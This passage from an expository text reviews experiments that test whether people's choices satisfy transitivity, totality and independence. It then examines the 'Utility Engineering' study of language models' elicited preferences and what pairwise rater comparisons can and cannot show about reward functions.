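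In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober used a test that allows for such variation. A strict transitive ranking can include at most two of the three preferences X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. So if a person's ranking is transitive on each occasion, even if it varies, the probabilities of these three choices add up to at most 2. For the person in the example, they add up to exactly 2. If all three probabilities were 0.8, the sum would be 2.4, and the person's preferences would have to be cyclic at least 40% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the data sets are consistent with transitive preferences.

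Someone can pass the test and still have cyclic preferences. A person who alternates between a cycle and the opposite cycle chooses each option in a pair half the time, so the three probabilities add up to only 1.5. Still, the evidence for cycles within a single person is much weaker than that for violations of consistency.

### Letting people decline to choose

Most experiments require participants to choose one of two options, so they record a choice for every pair, even pairs that the participant's preferences leave unranked. Forced choices can also make incomplete preferences look cyclical. Suppose the designer with two utility functions prefers P⁺ to the slightly worse P, but ranks neither against Q. If the designer picks P over Q one day and Q over P⁺ the next, these choices form a cycle with the preference for P⁺ over P. If a coin toss settles each unranked pair, this happens a quarter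 of the time.

One solution is to let people put off the decision. *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency* (Costa-Gomes et al., 2022) compared participants who had to choose between real goods with participants who could defer the choice at a small cost. The second group's choices were generally more consistent. We would expect this if forcing a choice produces arbitrary answers for unranked pairs, but people may also defer because a comparison takes effort or because they are likely to make a mistake.

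Another solution is to let participants leave the choice to a random device. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl offered this option in a 2019 experiment, alongside a gamble with known probabilities and one with unknown probabilities. As the known chance of winning rises, someone with total preferences should be indifferent at one value at most. Choosing the device at several values suggests a range in which the person doesn't rank the gambles, like the interval from 0.80 to 0.95 for the robot's designer. Many participants chose the device repeatedly. But someone who likes mixtures would too, and the valuations from 2,102 participants suggest that liking mixtures is common. Repeated randomization is therefore evidence against totality or consistency, but we can't tell from it which one fails.

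### Whether people endorse the properties

People might violate a property and still want their choices to satisfy it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this on 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, in three stages:

1. Participants saw several rules, including transitivity and independence, and decided whether to let each rule make a choice for them or to make the choice themselves. They also saw reversed rules, such as "if A is preferred to B and B to C, then C is preferred to A".
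2. They chose between lotteries that earlier studies had found likely to provoke violations.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. They could change the choices, reject the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone.

Eighty-three percent of participants accepted transitivity, and the same share accepted independence, while only about 10% accepted the typical reversed rule. Yet 43% of those who accepted transitivity violated it, as did 75% of those who accepted independence. These rates are partly due to the lotteries being chosen to be difficult. Noise also contributed, since 46% of those who accepted the rule of always making the same choice from the same pair broke it.

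Across all the rules, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts, rejected the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as corrected mistakes.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data separately for each rule. Participants may revise their choices just because someone points out a conflict, so revisions towards the genuine rules need to be compared with revisions towards the reversed ones. Participants revised more often towards the genuine rule for transitivity and for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that an option chosen from three should still be chosen when one of the others is removed. There was no clear difference for the independence condition on mixtures. A new experiment with 451 participants tested only the independence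 of irrelevant alternatives and confirmed the original findings, with smaller effects.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognize violations that involve mixtures, even when someone points them out. People may instead understand these violations and stand by them. Bayle and colleagues cite experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which participants kept violating independence after reading arguments for it. A reward function fitted to people's comparisons may therefore correct their cycles, which they would welcome, but also override attitudes to risk that they would want to keep.

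### Language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to make thousands of comparisons each. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times, presenting the two events in both orders.

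They then fitted a utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x) to each outcome x, so that the probability of choosing x over y is:

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, if the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean about 84% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

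To test transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences formed a cycle. The rate was lower for larger models and fell below 1% for the largest, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce. This is strong evidence that the largest models' choices are mostly transitive. But 500 outcomes form more than 20 million sets of three, so even a rate of 1% would mean about 200,000 cycles. Most random sets also contain outcomes that are easy to rank, unlike Tversky's gambles, which differed by small steps in opposite directions.

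The evidence on totality is weaker. As a proxy, Mazeika and colleagues measured how confidently models choose, and found that larger models choose more confidently. But a model that gives each answer half of the time may be indifferent, which is compatible with totality. A model that always picks the first option also scores 50% once the results from both orders are combined. The only possible answers were "A" and "B", so there was no way to leave a pair unranked.

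One test of expected utility compared a model's utility for a lottery with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. Some lotteries stated the probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100. Others left the model to estimate them. For example, the lottery might be a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election, with a win by each individual candidate as an outcome. For both kinds of lottery, the average gap was smaller in more capable models.

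In this test, the scale of the fitted utilities comes from how reliably a model chooses one option over another, whereas in the expected utility theorem it comes from comparisons between gambles. A model could therefore rank all gambles by expected utility and still fail the test if the two scales differ. A small average gap could also hide reversals like Allais's, which appear only for particular gambles.

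Answers to such questions may not predict what a model does elsewhere. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. The measurements date from early 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. If the trends have continued, those models would fit expected utility more closely, but that is an extrapolation.

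The human comparisons used to train language models are even less informative about these properties, because they usually record only which of two responses a rater preferred. Testing transitivity requires comparisons among at least three responses to the same prompt, and testing totality requires letting raters say they can't rank a pair. Testing consistency or convexity requires comparisons between gambles over responses, which raters rarely see. A reward function can therefore fit the data well even if the raters' preferences over distributions have no expected-utility representation.
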